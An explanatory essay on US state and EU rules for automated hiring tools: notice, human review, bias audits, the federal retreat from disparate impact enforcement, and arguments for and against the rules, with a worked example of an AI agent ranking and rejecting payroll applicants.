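California's privacy rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. A decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The rules do not cover employers with such a reviewer, which gives employers an incentive to conduct real reviews, provided that somebody checks whether they do.

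Employers also don't have to offer an opt-out or appeal if they use the system only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This is one of the few rules that depend on validity. To rely on the exception safely, an employer needs evidence that the scores reflect performance at work, which the published experiments on LLM screening don't provide.

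California's civil rights rules have covered automated systems since October 2025. Employers may not use a system that discriminates, even unintentionally, unless they have a legal defence. They must keep the system's data for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias.

Colorado has replaced its AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, with a narrower law. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law may therefore apply even when a recruiter reads every file, if a score appears beside each one. On appeal, the human reviewer must consider the primary evidence and may not "default to the system output".

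The law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. This exemption could matter because several recruiters in the earlier interview study relied on AI summaries. If a summary omits a payroll applicant's certificate, a recruiter may reject her without any tool having scored her. If the tool gives her a low score because the certificate is missing, she can have the omission corrected but can't demand a correction of the score. She can ask for a human review, but the employer may have filled the job by then.

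Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. The state postponed its detailed rules on notice in June 2026, so employers must give notice but have no final instructions on how. Connecticut's lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to make employers explain the main reasons for an unfavourable decision. The state's law prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, and only the state attorney general can enforce its duty to give notice (Ogletree Deakins, a law firm).

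### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The state laws matter more because federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints. Its plan to withdraw its guidelines on selection procedures follows the same policy.

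Applicants can still sue over disparate impact under the statutes, as Mobley did, but they have lost an investigator that could demand an employer's records at no charge to them. This loss is serious for claims about software, because the evidence consists of thousands of other people's scores.

The administration also opposes state rules on AI. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and criticised Colorado's law. After a federal lawsuit, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 act, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. A pending challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the replacement law, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

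### The case against these rules

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, set out employers' objections to Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has not estimated what the rules will cost. The Chamber also objects that employers must comply from 1 January 2027, shortly after the final version is due. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but this doesn't bind him. The complaint about timing is hard to dispute, and the Chamber's request for 12 months to prepare seems reasonable for small employers.

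The Chamber also objects to the scope. Under the draft, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree. He is right that agreement proves little, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which it is better placed than the applicant to collect.

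The draft also requires employers to name each source of personal data, including those their vendors use, and in some cases to list within 15 days every outside company that holds relevant data. The Chamber wants employers to have to disclose only the categories of sources and the company that supplied the data directly, but an applicant who wants to correct a mistake needs to know which company made it.

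Employers may also give up useful tools to avoid an audit. In experiments, the newest models showed less bias over names than human employers have shown in field studies, and New York City requires no audit of human recruiters. A company that returned to manual screening could therefore discriminate more and leave less evidence of it. The risk depends on the tool. Rules aimed at automated decisions would probably have had little effect on PSG's voice agent, because it only gathered information.

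### The case for them

Workers' representatives argue that people can't challenge a system they don't know about. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente. The company's software scores her empathy, and she has had trouble with it because her voice is hoarse. Unless someone explains how the software calculates the score, a worker in her position can't show that it is measuring her voice rather than how she treats patients.

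Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had backed in 2026. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called this "a breakthrough moment in tech policy", as Merchant reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026). She said employers' use of monitoring and algorithmic management had been the "wild west" until then. The phrase overlooks discrimination and privacy law, but it fairly describes how little US law there was on automated discipline.

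Some critics consider the new laws too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the Colorado law exempts many industries and doesn't let people sue when a company violates their rights. SB 947 has the same limit on private lawsuits. New York City's experience supports this criticism, since a law that depends on one agency achieves little if the agency doesn't look for violations. Private lawsuits would put more pressure on employers to comply, but they would also expose employers to claims over minor errors in a notice.

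### An agent that rejects half the applicants overnight

Suppose 300 people apply for a payroll job at a large for-profit hospital group. At 2 a.m. an agent ranks them and emails a rejection to the bottom 150, and in the morning a recruiter reads the other 150 files. The table shows the main duties in each of three places, assuming the job and the applicants are both there.

| | New York City | California | EU |
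|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent covered? | Yes, because the employer relies only on its ranking for the rejections | Yes, under the privacy rules from 1 January 2027, because no human is involved | Yes, under Article 22, and under the AI Act's high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 |
| Before use | Bias audit, published summary, ten business days' notice | Detailed notice | Find an exception to Article 22; tell applicants about the automated decision and its logic |
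| After a rejection | No explanation or appeal under Local Law 144 | Information on request; human appeal unless the employer offered an opt-out or the hiring exception applies | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the employer relied on necessity or consent |
| Main gap | A bad audit result requires no action | SB 947 doesn't cover applicants | Most duties to manage risk don't apply yet |

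General discrimination law applies in all three places. If the agent rejects far more women than men, the employer may have to justify the ranking even if it has followed the other rules.

The EU is the only one of the three where the overnight rejection may be unlawful even if the hospital gives notice and ranks applicants fairly. The hospital would probably argue that automation was necessary to enter into a contract with the person it hired. European data protection authorities have accepted in their guidance that automation can be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications. The argument is weak for 300 applications, which a recruiter could read in a day.

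Suppose the hospital instead has the agent propose the 150 rejections, and a recruiter approves the list after two minutes. In California, her approval doesn't count as human involvement because she hasn't analysed the output or any other information, so the duties remain. In the EU, the hospital still draws strongly on the ranking, so Article 22 probably still applies. In New York City, the hospital still relies only on the tool because she has considered nothing else.

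If she instead reads all 150 files and gives each applicant's experience as much weight as the ranking, the hospital no longer needs an audit in New York City and falls outside California's privacy rules. It also has a good argument that Article 22 doesn't apply. But the agent will still count as high-risk under the AI Act from December 2027.
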